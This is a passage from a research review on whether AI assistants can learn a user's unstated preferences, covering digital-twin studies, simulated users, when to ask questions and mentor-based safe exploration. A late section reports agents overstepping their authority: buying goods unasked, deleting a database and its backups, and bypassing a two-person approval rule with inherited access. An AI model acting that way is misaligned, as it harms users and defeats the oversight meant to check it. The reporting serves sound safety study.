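The mega-study, as its authors call it, uses two measures. *Accuracy* is how close the twin's answer comes to the person's:

accuracy = 1 − (distance between the two answers) / (range of the scale)

If Ana answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. *Correlation*, calculated for each question across all participants, measures how well the twins reproduce the differences between people. It is 1 if the twins' answers rise and fall exactly with the people's answers, and 0 if there is no such relationship.

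Suppose four people rate how much late arrivals bother them, and two systems predict their ratings:

| | Ana | Ben | Carla | David | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own rating | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | | |
| First system | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Second system | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 0.83 | 1 |

Both systems' predictions are always one point off. But the first has no information about the individuals, while the second correctly predicts who minds late arrivals more, and subtracting one point from each of its predictions would make them all correct. High accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that a system has learned about a particular person.

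These are the averages over all outcomes in the mega-study, with the error also converted to a seven-point scale:

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Average error in points | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, random answers | 0.629 | 2.23 | 0.00 |
| None, answers from the language model | 0.734 | 1.60 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 1.52 | 0.145 |
| Answers to all 500 questions | 0.748 | 1.51 | 0.197 |

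The difference in accuracy between the last two rows is not statistically significant. The correlation improved but is still low. If answers followed a bell curve, predictions with a correlation of 0.20 would correctly rank two people's answers 56% of the time, compared with 55% using demographic facts alone and 50% by guessing.

Newer language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not solve the problem. The highest correlation in any configuration was 0.232. A summary about a tenth the length of the full set of answers did about as well.

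The results behind these averages varied widely between outcomes. For ratings of how much participants felt a lack of control, the full set of answers raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555. The original questionnaire included scales for anxiety and depression, which may have been unusually relevant to that feeling.

### Did the answers contain the information?

The language model might have failed to use information in the 500 answers. To test this, Peng and colleagues gave the same answers to XGBoost, a conventional machine-learning method that could also learn from up to 650 other participants who had answered the new question. Its correlation still stayed below 0.29. The twins had no answers to the new question to learn from, yet they did about as well as XGBoost did after learning from 180 participants.

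This suggests that the 500 answers contained little information about most of the new outcomes. Some of the remaining error may also come from participants answering inconsistently. The mega-study compares the twins with random answers and with simpler twins, but not with the same people's answers on another day, so it can't show how close any method could have come.

### Blind spots shared by many twins

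Peng and colleagues also identified five distortions in the twins' answers. The answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins also relied heavily on stereotypes. On a seven-point scale, a twin's answer was on average 1.5 points away from the answer of the person it represented, but 0.8 points away from that of a twin given only demographic facts and 1.1 points away from that of the language model without personal data.

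Twins were more accurate for people with higher incomes, more education and moderate political views. Compared with their human counterparts, they were also more likely to answer that people can be trusted, more accepting of algorithms in hiring, and less likely to describe targeted advertising as intrusive. An assistant with this last distortion might assume that Ana doesn't mind sharing her data.

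The remaining distortion is *hyper-rationality*. Twins tended to know the correct answer when people didn't, and to choose more strategically than people did. Toubia and colleagues had found a similar pattern when they asked about a vaccine that carried a 5% risk of death but prevented a flu that carried a 10% risk. About 45% of people refused the vaccine, but only 4% of their twins did.

Such distortions would be blind spots in an assistant's models of many users. More answers from Ana may not correct them, because the language model interprets those answers with the same tendencies. Her reactions might not reveal them either, since she sees only one model, as Fell's participants did.

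A developer can find an error that digital twins share by comparing many people with their twins, but correcting it doesn't make the model better at telling those people apart. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, adjusted twins' answers to personality questions by the average error on each question. This largely removed the difference between the twins' and the people's average trait scores but barely changed the correlation for individual questions. If a system overestimates everyone's tolerance of late trains by one point, subtracting that point won't reveal that Ana minds them more than Ben does.

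### Why other tests look more favourable

The original test of the same twins seemed much more encouraging. Toubia and colleagues held back 88 of the 500 questions, mostly from well-known psychology experiments and a study of purchases, and had the twins predict those answers from the rest. The twins were 71.7% accurate. When participants answered the same questions again two weeks or more later, they matched their own first answers with 81.7% accuracy, so the twins achieved 88% of the human figure. But random answers were 59.2% accurate, which is 72% of the human figure, so the twins covered 56% of the distance between random answers and people's own consistency.

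The test did not include twins built only from demographic facts, so it can't show how much the other answers contributed. It also used famous experiments, which is a problem because language models may know the published results. Peng and colleagues found that twins strongly tended to stick with default options in a classic experiment, as people do, but not in a new one.

The more substantial positive evidence comes from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). The researchers revised their analysis in November 2026 with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. For the study, an AI interviewer spent two hours talking with each of 1,052 American adults about their lives. The participants also answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes and circumstances, and played economic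 games for real money. Three of the researchers have since founded a company that develops simulations of people.

| Test | Measure | Demographic facts | Rich personal data | Same person later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, 164 new outcomes | Closeness | 74.6% | 74.8% | not reported |
| Toubia and colleagues, 17 tasks | Closeness | not tested | 71.7% | 81.7% |
| Park and colleagues, social survey | Exact match | 60.4% | 72.8% | 79.5% |
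| Park and colleagues, economic games | Closeness | 73% | 71% | 79% |

On the social survey, the interview and the person's other survey answers together closed 65% of the gap between the accuracy of predictions from demographic facts and the consistency of people's own answers. In the mega-study, 500 answers hardly improved accuracy. Several differences between the tests help explain the different results.

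Park and colleagues counted only exact matches on the survey questions. A system that picks the middle of a scale to limit its error scores badly under this rule, but well when close answers get partial credit. They also gave their demographic twins only five facts (age, gender, race, political ideology and party), compared with 14 in the mega-study, so there was more room for improvement.

Park and colleagues also report much higher correlations, but they calculate them across the questions answered by one person, whereas the mega-study calculates them across the people who answered one question. Nearly everyone likes punctual trains and dislikes dirty toilets, so predictions based on the average answer to each question will correlate well with Ana's answers without using any information about her. Zhang and Ma calculated both versions for twins built from the Twin-2K-500 data. The correlations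 within a person were medium to large. Those across people were mostly below 0.30, and in about half of the tasks they were within the range expected from random answers.

The overlap between the personal data and the test questions probably matters most. Park and colleagues removed 27 survey questions that closely matched questions from the interview. Including them would have raised the score of twins built from the interview alone from 69.4% to 72.4%. Even among the remaining questions, a language model judged that the transcripts stated the answer in 10.5% of cases, and stated or implied it in 41.4%. For example, someone who told the interviewer about being on disability benefits for years had in effect answered a later question about having a supervisor at work.

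Such clues were mostly missing for the economic games. The transcripts offered a basis for predicting how someone would play in only 5.5% of cases, and the rich data brought no improvement. Predicting that everyone would make the average choice in each game worked about as well as any of the twins. But overlap does not explain the whole benefit of interviews, because on survey questions whose answers were neither stated nor clearly implied, twins built from interviews still did five percentage points better than those built from demographic facts.

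A favourable result from Germany fits this pattern. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built twins of 500 people from a long-running household survey with more than 900 questions and answers per person in a single year. On 183 questions held back from the same survey, the best configurations reached an accuracy of 78.8% and a correlation of 0.59. The mega-study also calculated its correlation across people, so the choice of measure can't explain the difference between the two results. But questions in a household survey are often closely related, since you can infer a lot about someone's other answers from their job and living situation. The figures are also the best of 60 configurations, which makes them somewhat optimistic.

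### Do the predictions differ from the average?

If Ana's preferences were typical, an assistant could serve her well without learning anything about her. It needs personal data for the cases where she differs from other people, so a useful test compares its predictions about her with those it would make for anyone.

Park and colleagues compared twins of 200 participants with the actual person and with a generic simulation that had no personal information. Twins with only demographic facts agreed with the generic simulation 75% of the time and with the person 61% of the time. With interviews and survey answers, agreement with the generic simulation fell to 64%, and agreement with the person rose to 73%. In the mega-study, by contrast, even fully informed twins were closer to the generic simulation than to the person. Park and colleagues' results show that rich data can bring a twin closer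 to the person than to a generic simulation, at least on topics close to those the person has talked about.

Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, found no such improvement with less targeted data. They gave language models people's social media posts and had them fill in a personality questionnaire as those people. The posts did not consistently make the answers more accurate than general population tendencies or the models' default answers, and longer extracts did not steadily reduce the error. The models did better with people near the middle of each trait than with those at the extremes, so an acceptable average can hide failures for the people who most need a personal model. The study used older models, such as GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, and current ones may extract more from the same posts.

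### Volume and relevance

The gains from more answers also shrink quickly. When Park and colleagues removed a random 80% of each interview, accuracy on the social survey fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. The remaining 20%, equivalent to 24 minutes of conversation, therefore provided about three-quarters of the full interview's improvement over demographic facts. Kinzinger and Hartmann likewise found that the least informative quarter of their questions added little.

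The relevance of the answers matters more than their number. Zhang and Ma predicted answers to personality questions from different sets of personal information. Using only information highly relevant to personality worked almost as well as using all of it, and occasionally better. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) describes a method that selects relevant information automatically. For each new question, it identifies what the answer might depend on, then searches the person's earlier answers for evidence. However, it can only find evidence that an earlier question happened to produce.

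Everyone in the mega-study answered the same 500 questions, which were fixed before anyone knew what the twins would have to predict. The results therefore show how little a large general questionnaire can contribute to unfamiliar predictions, but not what the same time would achieve if the system chose its questions to find its own mistakes. Ana could answer 500 questions about her personality without mentioning late trains, while a single choice between trains arriving at 18:00 and 23:00 would give the assistant its first evidence of her preference.

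OPEN and GATE, which ask adaptive questions, both learned faster than simpler methods in some tests with real people, but those tests covered the same kind of decision as the questions. Neither study shows whether well-chosen questions about articles or trains would also help predict how someone responds to an invitation.

The interviews by Park and colleagues come closer, because the AI interviewer decided when to ask follow-up questions and the test covered many topics. But no group answered only the scripted questions, so the benefit of the follow-ups is unknown. Twins built from interviews did about as well as twins built from fixed survey questions (69.4% against 69.3%), but this isn't a fair comparison of adaptive and fixed questions, because the survey twins had the person's answers to other questions from the same survey they had to predict. The interviewer was also following up on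 people's life stories, and had no model of them to check for errors.

### What simulated users can't reveal

Many of the systems that choose their own questions have been tested mainly on simulated users, because they are cheap, never get tired and come with a list of correct answers. But simulated users are unsuitable for measuring unknown unknowns, because that list contains only considerations that the designer thought of or that a language model generated for the designer. Often these even come from the criteria or features that the system already uses. CAPE's simulated users cared about criteria from CAPE's list, and the investors in the test of GUIDE had weights on features from GUIDE's catalogue.

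Suppose 20 considerations matter to Ana when she travels, and the designer knows of 15. The designer creates a simulated Ana with these 15, and the assistant discovers 14 of them. It scores 93% in the simulation but has found only 70% of what matters to the real Ana. More simulations would not reveal the five considerations the designer doesn't know about.

A designer can make the test harder by deleting a consideration from the system's list but leaving it in the simulated user's. This checks whether the system can find a known kind of gap, which is a sensible way to catch faults before involving people. It doesn't show how often such gaps occur with real people, or how hard they are to find. If similar language models play the user and ask the questions, they may also raise the same obvious considerations and miss the same unusual ones.

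Simulated users also behave differently from people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) had 451 people work with AI agents on 165 tasks and compared these people with 31 simulators. People gave nuanced judgements of the agents' work, while the simulators' feedback was uniformly more positive. More capable language models were not necessarily more realistic users. This matters for an assistant that relies on complaints to find its mistakes, because a simulated Ana might praise a booking that would annoy the real Ana.

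The problem extends beyond feedback. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) examined 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks and found a large gap between their behaviour and real users'. The simulators missed some patterns common among real users and showed others that real users did not. Combining two simulators with different strengths was a first step towards closing the gap.

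A simulated user with a written list of preferences also has unusually good self-knowledge. Unless its designer instructs it otherwise, it can report everything on the list when asked, unlike the students studied by Bond and colleagues. A digital twin of a real person would not solve this problem, because it has the distortions described above and may lack the preferences that make the person unusual.

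### What a fair test would hold out

A fair test of adaptive questions would randomly assign real people to answer either those questions or a good fixed questionnaire that takes the same amount of time. The system should then predict decisions it has not seen, using the same language model for both groups. Otherwise, a better result could come from a better model rather than better questions.

The test should include whole kinds of decision that the assistant has not asked about. If the assistant has asked about trains, predicting choices between other trains is easier, so the test should also include hotels, restaurants or invitations. People who did not design the system should select these decisions from participants' real lives, without showing them to the designers beforehand. They should also remove test questions that closely repeat something the system asked, as Park and colleagues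 did.

Some decisions should come from a later date, since an assistant has to predict the future. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) does this with a Dutch survey panel, building each persona from answers given before 2023 and testing it on the same person's answers from 2023 onwards. A test of an assistant should also hold back some decisions from before the interview, because the assistant's questions can't have influenced those.

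Interpreting the result requires comparing the predictions with the average person's choice and with predictions based on demographic facts. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) allows the demographic comparison by giving its twins either a demographic profile or a full one. Some participants should also face the same decisions twice, to show how predictable they are.

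Overall accuracy alone would not show whether the system had closed its invisible gaps. The researchers should record the system's confidence in each prediction and check whether its confident predictions fail more often than that confidence implies. They should report separate results for decisions where the person chooses differently from most people. After each confident mistake, they could ask the person for the reason and have someone else check whether the model already contained it. If the reason seems to be missing, the researchers would need to confirm it with further choices.

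Such a test would have to be much larger than the 12-participant studies common in robotics. Suppose fixed questions lead to 75% correct predictions and adaptive questions to 78%, and each participant makes 20 test decisions. The researchers would need nearly 160 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual significance level, even if the only variation came from chance in individual answers. Detecting an improvement on rare exceptions, such as the evenings when Ana's sister meets her at the station, would take more people or many more decisions from each.

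## When should a system stop searching, and what should it do about the gaps that remain?

Ana's assistant has to decide after every answer whether to ask another question, whereas researchers can wait for a study with hundreds of participants. It may miss something important if it stops too early, but if it never stops, Ana would save no effort over booking her own trains. The assistant can't list what it hasn't found, but it can estimate how likely the next question is to turn up something new, and it can act more carefully where a gap would have serious consequences.

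### When a search can succeed

The standard mathematical model for a series of decisions is the *Markov decision process*. In each situation the decision-maker chooses an action, which brings a reward and leads, with certain probabilities, to the next situation. The model normally assumes that she knows every available action. *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) drops this assumption. Its decision-maker knows only some of the actions but suspects there are others. She can also choose to *explore*, which may reveal a new action.

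Let D(*t*) be the probability that the *t*-th attempt at exploring succeeds when exactly one action is still hidden and all earlier attempts have failed. The probability that the action is still hidden after *t* attempts is then

(1 − D(1)) × (1 − D(2)) × … × (1 − D(*t*))

Everything depends on the sum D(1) + D(2) + D(3) + …, continued forever. If this sum is finite and no single attempt is certain to succeed, there is a chance that the action will never come to light, and no method can guarantee near-optimal decisions. If the sum is infinite, such a method exists. Two series that both start with a 25% chance of success show the difference:

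| Attempts | Still hidden if D = 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, … (finite sum) | Still hidden if D = 1/4, 1/5, 1/6, … (infinite sum) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 10 | 55% | 23% |
| 100 | 50.5% | 2.9% |
| 1,000 | 50.05% | 0.3% |

In the first series, which Halpern and colleagues use as their example, the chances shrink so fast that even endless exploring finds the better action less than half the time. This holds even if the decision-maker knows that exactly one better action exists and how much it is worth.

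Even when the sum is infinite, the search can be impractically long. In the second series, the sum grows like the logarithm of the number of attempts, so reducing the risk of missing the action from 10% to 1% raises the number of attempts needed from 27 to 297. If the sum grows only like the logarithm of a logarithm, the same reduction can raise it from roughly 8,100 to about 10⁴³. Halpern and colleagues prove that learning takes polynomial time with logarithmic growth and exponential time with the slower growth.

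Their algorithm stops exploring a situation once the discovery probabilities add up to a threshold. For a single situation, a threshold of ln(1/δ) keeps the risk of missing the hidden action to at most δ. If each question has a 5% chance of revealing Ana's dislike of late arrivals, and the assistant accepts a 5% risk of missing it, the threshold is about 3.0 and the assistant can stop after 60 questions.

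The chance would stay constant if the assistant showed Ana randomly chosen journeys from a timetable that included late trains. If it kept asking "Is there anything else?", the chance would probably fall quickly, because she would run out of things that came to mind. So when an assistant's questions stop producing anything new, it should try a different kind of question before concluding that nothing is left to find.

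### From unknown actions to unknown considerations

The formula for what is still hidden applies to anything an attempt may reveal, including a consideration. The guarantee of near-optimal decisions is harder to extend to considerations. When the decision-maker discovers a new action, what she has learned about the old ones remains true, and she can try the new one and observe the reward. But when Ana's assistant discovers that arrival times matter, it also finds that its estimate of the value of her time was wrong. The assistant also rarely observes how satisfied Ana is, and it doesn't know the discovery probabilities that the algorithm needs.

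*Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (Innes and Lascarides, 2019) extends the approach to unknown variables by adding an expert who sometimes points out a better action. Suppose Ana tells the assistant after one journey that it should have booked the fast train, and after another that it should have booked the slow one. If the prices and travel times were the same for both journeys, the assistant can't reconcile the two corrections, so it asks her what differed, and she can name the arrival time.

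In a simulated factory with 14 variables, an agent that initially knew about only one of them learned near-optimal behaviour this way. It learned faster if it kept its earlier knowledge when it added a variable. Innes and Lascarides also prove that the agent's average loss eventually falls to a level the expert tolerates, so gaps can remain only if they add little to that loss. In a smaller simulation, for example, a tolerant expert never told a coffee-fetching robot that it could take an umbrella, because the robot was already doing well enough.

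The proof assumes an expert who knows everything and never makes mistakes, and preferences that don't change or vary at random. Ana sometimes makes mistakes, which would look like contradictions, and she may put up with a bad booking without correcting it or be unable to say what differed. Asking her to compare two specific journeys is still a good way to follow up on contradictory choices, because the question doesn't require a list of possible answers.

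### Estimating what is still unseen

The assistant can estimate its chance of finding something new from the answers it already has. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, with whom he had worked on breaking German codes during the war. The *Good–Turing estimate* is

chance that the next mention is new ≈ considerations mentioned exactly once / all mentions

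Suppose Ana mentions considerations 40 times in her answers. Price and speed come up many times, but six others come up only once. The chance that the next one she mentions will be new is about 6/40, or 15%.

The estimate comes from treating each of the 40 mentions as if it had come last. A mention would then have been new only if the same consideration appeared nowhere among the other 39, which is true of six mentions. If the assistant later had 80 mentions and only two considerations mentioned just once, the estimate would be 2.5%, and more questions of the same kind would hardly be worthwhile.

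The estimate doesn't show how many considerations are missing. A 15% chance could come from one that Ana mentions fairly often or from a hundred that she mentions very rarely. The estimate also doesn't show how much the missing considerations matter to her.

More importantly, the method assumes that each mention is an independent draw from a distribution that never changes. An assistant that chooses its questions breaks this assumption. If it asks about 20 topics once each, it gets 20 single mentions and an estimate of 100%, even if the list is complete. If it stays on one topic, as the Mixtral interviewer did with post-apocalyptic fiction, the same considerations keep coming up, so the estimate approaches zero while whole areas remain unexplored.

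New circumstances cause a similar problem. Forty mentions from conversations about Ana's commute don't show what she would mention when choosing a hotel or travelling with a broken leg. Her preferences can also change. If she has a child, considerations that couldn't have come up last year may matter most on her next journey, while some old ones no longer apply.

Even with a fixed set of topics, how often people mention something can be a poor guide to how often it affects them. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, asked 73 experienced users to recall a time when an AI agent hadn't carried out a task as they expected. Their accounts covered 14 of the 23 kinds of failure on the study's list. When participants then read descriptions of individual kinds, at least one person had experienced each of the 23. For example, 81% of those asked about excessive flattery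 had experienced it, but nobody had brought it up. Each participant described only one case, so they hadn't necessarily forgotten the nine missing kinds. But the kinds that participants recalled most often were not the ones that most of them had experienced.

The researchers compiled their list from Reddit posts. They found 17 categories by reading 120 posts about failures, then had a language model search larger and larger samples for anything that didn't fit. This added six more categories, and they stopped when a round produced nothing new. This stopping rule is less reliable when rounds are small. If a consideration comes up in 1% of Ana's answers, a round of 20 answers has an 82% chance of missing it.

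A random sample provides a better check. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted 695 reported incidents into 12 kinds of failure, then checked 280 randomly chosen records that their search had passed over. They found another 23 relevant incidents, all of which fitted the existing categories. With only 23 cases, as many as 12% of the incidents they missed could still be of an unknown kind. Ana's assistant could similarly pick a random one in ten of the bookings she makes herself and ask for her reasons. If it kept these answers separate from its interviews, the Good–Turing estimate would at least apply to the reasons she can name for the journeys she currently makes.

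### What a question costs

A small chance of finding something new may still justify a question if answering takes little effort. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, model this trade-off. In their model, a user has *n* preferences, each with two possible values. Users belong to one of two groups with opposite tastes, but each preference has a probability *p* of deviating from the group's. The assistant knows these probabilities but not which group the user belongs to. It asks about *k* preferences and guesses the rest. If *B* guesses are wrong, the user's benefit is

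benefit = *n* − *k* − *B*

One question therefore costs as much as one wrong guess. For ten preferences, the model gives these average benefits:

| Users | Chance of deviating | No question | One question | Two questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal groups | 10% | 5.0 | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| Two equal groups | 40% | 5.0 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| 90% in one group | 10% | 8.2 | 7.4 | 7.0 |

A single question is best in the first row because the answer usually reveals the user's group, and the group predicts the other nine preferences. In the second row, preferences are so irregular that knowing one barely helps the assistant predict the others. In the last row, the assistant does best on average by treating everyone as a member of the majority. It then gets nine out of ten preferences right for a typical majority user and one out of ten for a typical minority user.

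The best number of questions therefore depends on how much weight the designer gives to users who are badly served. Park, Donahue and Raghavan tested this with 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, this time counting each question as equivalent to 0.3 wrong guesses. Four questions gave the highest average benefit. Asking fewer than three was no better than asking none, so an assistant that judged its interview by the first two questions would have stopped too early. As the researchers gave more weight to the worst-served users, the best number rose to nine and then ten. In the theoretical model, which penalized each question more heavily, the best number eventually fell again as that weight increased.

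The model covers only gaps that the assistant already knows about. In the model, the assistant has a complete list of ten preferences, all equally important, and knows how they are distributed in the population. Ana's dislike of late arrivals would be an eleventh preference that none of the assistant's questions cover. The model also covers only one task, although an answer about arrival times would be useful for years.

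Effort is the only burden that Park, Donahue and Raghavan calculate, but questions also interrupt people. A question that takes ten seconds to answer is more annoying during a meeting than on the train home, so the assistant can save questions for a quiet moment unless a fare is about to expire.

People may also want to keep some information private, such as their financial situation, as the researchers note. Ana can give a latest arrival time without explaining that she is afraid of the walk home, and the assistant doesn't need to store the reason along with her address. In the study by Mittal and colleagues, users rated the exposure of personal information among the most serious failures, at 4.1 out of 5, although only one of the 14 people asked about it had experienced it.

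Once the assistant has put a price on asking, it can compare that price with the expected damage:

ask if (probability of a mistake) × (cost of the mistake) > (cost of asking)

If an unwanted ticket costs €75 and avoiding an interruption is worth €2 to Ana, the assistant should ask her whenever it thinks a mistake is more than 2.7% likely. If it is 99% confident, it expects to lose only 75 cents by not asking, so it buys the ticket. This rule works for known unknowns, but in a blind spot the 99% is wrong, and the assistant doesn't ask when it most needs to.

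### Planning for the worst plausible case

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that doesn't rely on its best guess. It has a *mentor*, for example a person, who can take over any decision. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It ranks its possible models of the world by probability and keeps the most probable ones until together they exceed a set share *b*, such as 95%.
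2. It works out how much reward each plan would bring under the worst of these models, and prefers the plan with the best worst case.
3. It picks a model of the world and a model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and estimates from them how well the mentor would do. If this estimate exceeds its own worst case by more than a random margin, the mentor decides. The mentor also decides if even the best plan has a worst case of zero.

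Suppose the assistant has never booked a train that arrives after 22:00. Its experience fits a model in which late arrivals are harmless. It fits another model equally well, one that is the same except that the first late arrival reduces all future rewards to zero. As long as the assistant keeps this second model, the worst case for a late train is zero reward, so it books a different train or leaves the decision to Ana, even if nobody has told it that late arrivals might matter.

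Cohen and Hutter prove that such an agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, while the probability that it defers falls towards zero. They also prove that it will probably never be the one to cause an event that has not happened before. The probability that it avoids this is at least

1 − (1 − *b*) / (starting probability of the model in which the event is ruinous)

This guarantee can require extreme pessimism. If the ruinous model starts with a probability of 0.01%, a 95% guarantee requires *b* = 99.9995%. At *b* = 95%, the formula gives a negative number, so there is no guarantee.

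The proof also assumes that the agent can observe its rewards and that the true model of the world is among those it considers. Except in very simple settings, no computer could do the full calculation. The performance results describe the long run and set no limit on how many decisions the mentor has to make first. For Ana, many of these decisions would be pointless, because a first trip on a new railway line is as unprecedented as a first late arrival.

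The protection also depends on what counts as a precedent. If Ana takes one late train on an evening when her sister meets her, late arrivals are no longer new. Arriving late without her sister would still be new, but the assistant would recognize this only if it considered a model that distinguishes the two cases.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, replace the calculation with a simpler rule. Their agent learns to predict what the mentor would do, but asks for help when the situation is too different from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the action it is about to take. It also occasionally asks at random. If the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern that is simple enough to learn, both the share of decisions on which the agent asks for help and the total additional risk of irreparable harm approach zero. Plaut and colleagues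 prove that without such a pattern, an agent that asks less and less often will in the worst case almost certainly cause irreparable harm, even if the mentor could always have prevented it.

The share of decisions on which the system asks a question may fall very slowly. Ignoring constant factors, the mathematical upper limit for 1,000 decisions is about 320 questions if one feature describes each situation, and about 850 if ten features do. A real assistant might need far fewer, but the proof doesn't guarantee this.

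The rule also works only if the measure of similarity includes the features that matter. An assistant that compared journeys only by price and travel time would treat a late train like the afternoon trains Ana has approved. It should use every column in the timetable to judge whether a journey is unfamiliar, even if its model of Ana uses only two.

### Learning where to ask for help

A system can have a blind spot in a situation that seems familiar, while many unfamiliar situations are harmless. In *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018) train an agent to predict its own blind spots from feedback. Their example is a self-driving car that learned to drive in a simulator without ambulances. On a real road, it confidently keeps driving when it should pull over, because it can't tell ambulances from other vehicles.

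The method treats a situation as a blind spot if the agent's action would be unacceptable in at least one real case that looks the same to the agent. One unacceptable action therefore establishes a blind spot, but many acceptable ones don't prove that a situation is safe. Ana may have been happy with ten bookings that look identical to the assistant only because they were all for the daytime. The method estimates how unreliable such feedback is and trains a classifier to predict blind spots in situations the agent hasn't encountered yet. When the classifier predicts one, the agent asks before it acts.

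The researchers tested this in two computer games with simulated supervisors. In one, a bird had to fly through gaps between pipes, and flying high was dangerous near copper pipes, which the agent couldn't distinguish from steel ones. With a supervisor who objected only to serious mistakes, the results were:

| When the agent asks | Share of decisions with a question | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 100% | 12.7 |
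| At blind spots learned from corrections | 14% | −125.4 |
| At blind spots learned from demonstrations | 23% | −186.5 |
| At blind spots learned from demonstrations, after a review of the differences | 5% | −373.5 |
| Never | 0% | −316.2 |

With corrections, the agent asked about one decision in seven and achieved 58% of the improvement that constant supervision would have brought. With reviewed demonstrations, it did worse than if it had never asked. The supervisor had flown low near copper pipes, so the demonstrations never showed the dangerous situations. The review then marked the agent's different choices at the start as acceptable, and the agent stopped asking about them. Ana's own bookings, used as training data, have the same weakness because she avoids the situations where the assistant would go wrong.

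The method assumes that blind spots are related to something the agent can observe, as ambulances are to a vehicle's size and colour. The method could also help with considerations that are missing from the data. The timetable doesn't mention the unlit path near Ana's flat, but if she rejects several evening journeys to that station, the assistant can learn to ask about the next one without knowing why she rejected them. However, it needs enough rejections to find the pattern, and one person may not provide many.

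### What happens when agents don't ask

Several studies from 2026 document what agents do when nobody has told them where their authority ends. Wang and colleagues compiled 695 incidents. The most common failure, in 261 of them, was that the agent did more than the user had asked or used information the user didn't know it could access. One journalist asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. The request and the stored payment card made the purchase possible, but the journalist had only wanted to know where to find cheap eggs.

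In 60 incidents, someone could see the problem but could not stop it in time, and 54 of these involved agents that worked largely on their own. A coding agent took about nine seconds to delete a company's database and its backups. These figures cover only publicly known incidents, so they don't show how often such failures occur.

The Reddit posts studied by Mittal and colleagues contained 276 complaints about agents that took consequential steps without asking and 81 about agents that asked unnecessarily. Users in the follow-up study rated unnecessary questions as one of the least serious failures, at 1.9 out of 5. They also tended to expect more serious failures to be harder to notice. These findings are a reason to tolerate some unnecessary questions. However, most of the posts came from communities where programmers discuss AI tools, and people who use an assistant to book trains may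 be less patient.

People can object to an unauthorised action even if they like the result. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), students generally rated an agent's work as successful but regretted that it had acted without their permission. The researchers call this *delegation regret*. Even students who had explicitly requested an action expected the agent to ask for approval before the final step. Students felt the most regret about an email task, which they also rated least successful, so the quality of the result may have contributed more to their regret than the researchers suggest.

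Agents also don't reliably become more careful when more is at stake. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five set-ups of widely used coding agents with incomplete instructions for maintaining computer systems. The agents acted on the wrong target mainly when the instructions left the target ambiguous, and hints about how much damage was possible had little effect. An assistant that follows the cost rule would ask more often as the possible damage increases, but developers may have to build in that behavior.

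Asking helps when the agent detects that something is missing. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that clarification would raise agents' success rate by 15.3 percentage points when the goal is incomplete or ambiguous, but would do little to prevent violations of constraints. Training can help an agent decide when to ask. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked about 85.6% of vague instructions and correctly judged whether clarification was necessary in 84% of all cases. But both studies concern gaps in the instructions. An assistant whose model of Ana has no place for arrival times would treat "Book me a train to Hamburg on Friday" as complete, so it wouldn't ask when she needs to arrive.

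### Asking in advance or at the moment of action

One answer given in advance can improve many later decisions. Ana can think about it without a fare expiring, and the assistant can try different kinds of question before a mistake can do any harm. But the assistant has to guess which situations will arise, and Ana has to imagine them. When the assistant asks just before acting, she is considering a specific train on a specific evening. She may recognise a problem that she would never have mentioned in an interview, and she knows whether her sister is in town.

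Asking at the moment of action works only if the assistant notices that it should ask and Ana reads what she approves. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent can skip an approval step, that the step can be missing for the one operation that matters, and that people who approve things routinely may stop checking them. In one case, Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's access rights and bypassed a rule that two people had to approve changes. Written limits aren't secure either, because the agent may weigh them against other instructions. A payment card that blocks non-refundable tickets unless Ana confirms the purchase would protect her better.

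It makes sense to use advance questions for decisions that come up often, and to rely on caution for those that are unfamiliar and hard to undo. For Ana's bookings, this could mean:

| Journey | Refundable ticket | Non-refundable ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to many she has approved | Book and inform her | Book up to a price she has set |
| Unfamiliar in some respect | Book, point out what is new and remind her before the refund deadline | Ask first, showing the full journey |

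The column for refundable tickets shows what the assistant can do when it can't reach Ana. If it finds a train that arrives at 23:30, it can pay a few euros more for a refundable ticket. She then has time to notice the late arrival and return the ticket, even if neither she nor the assistant had considered the arrival time before.
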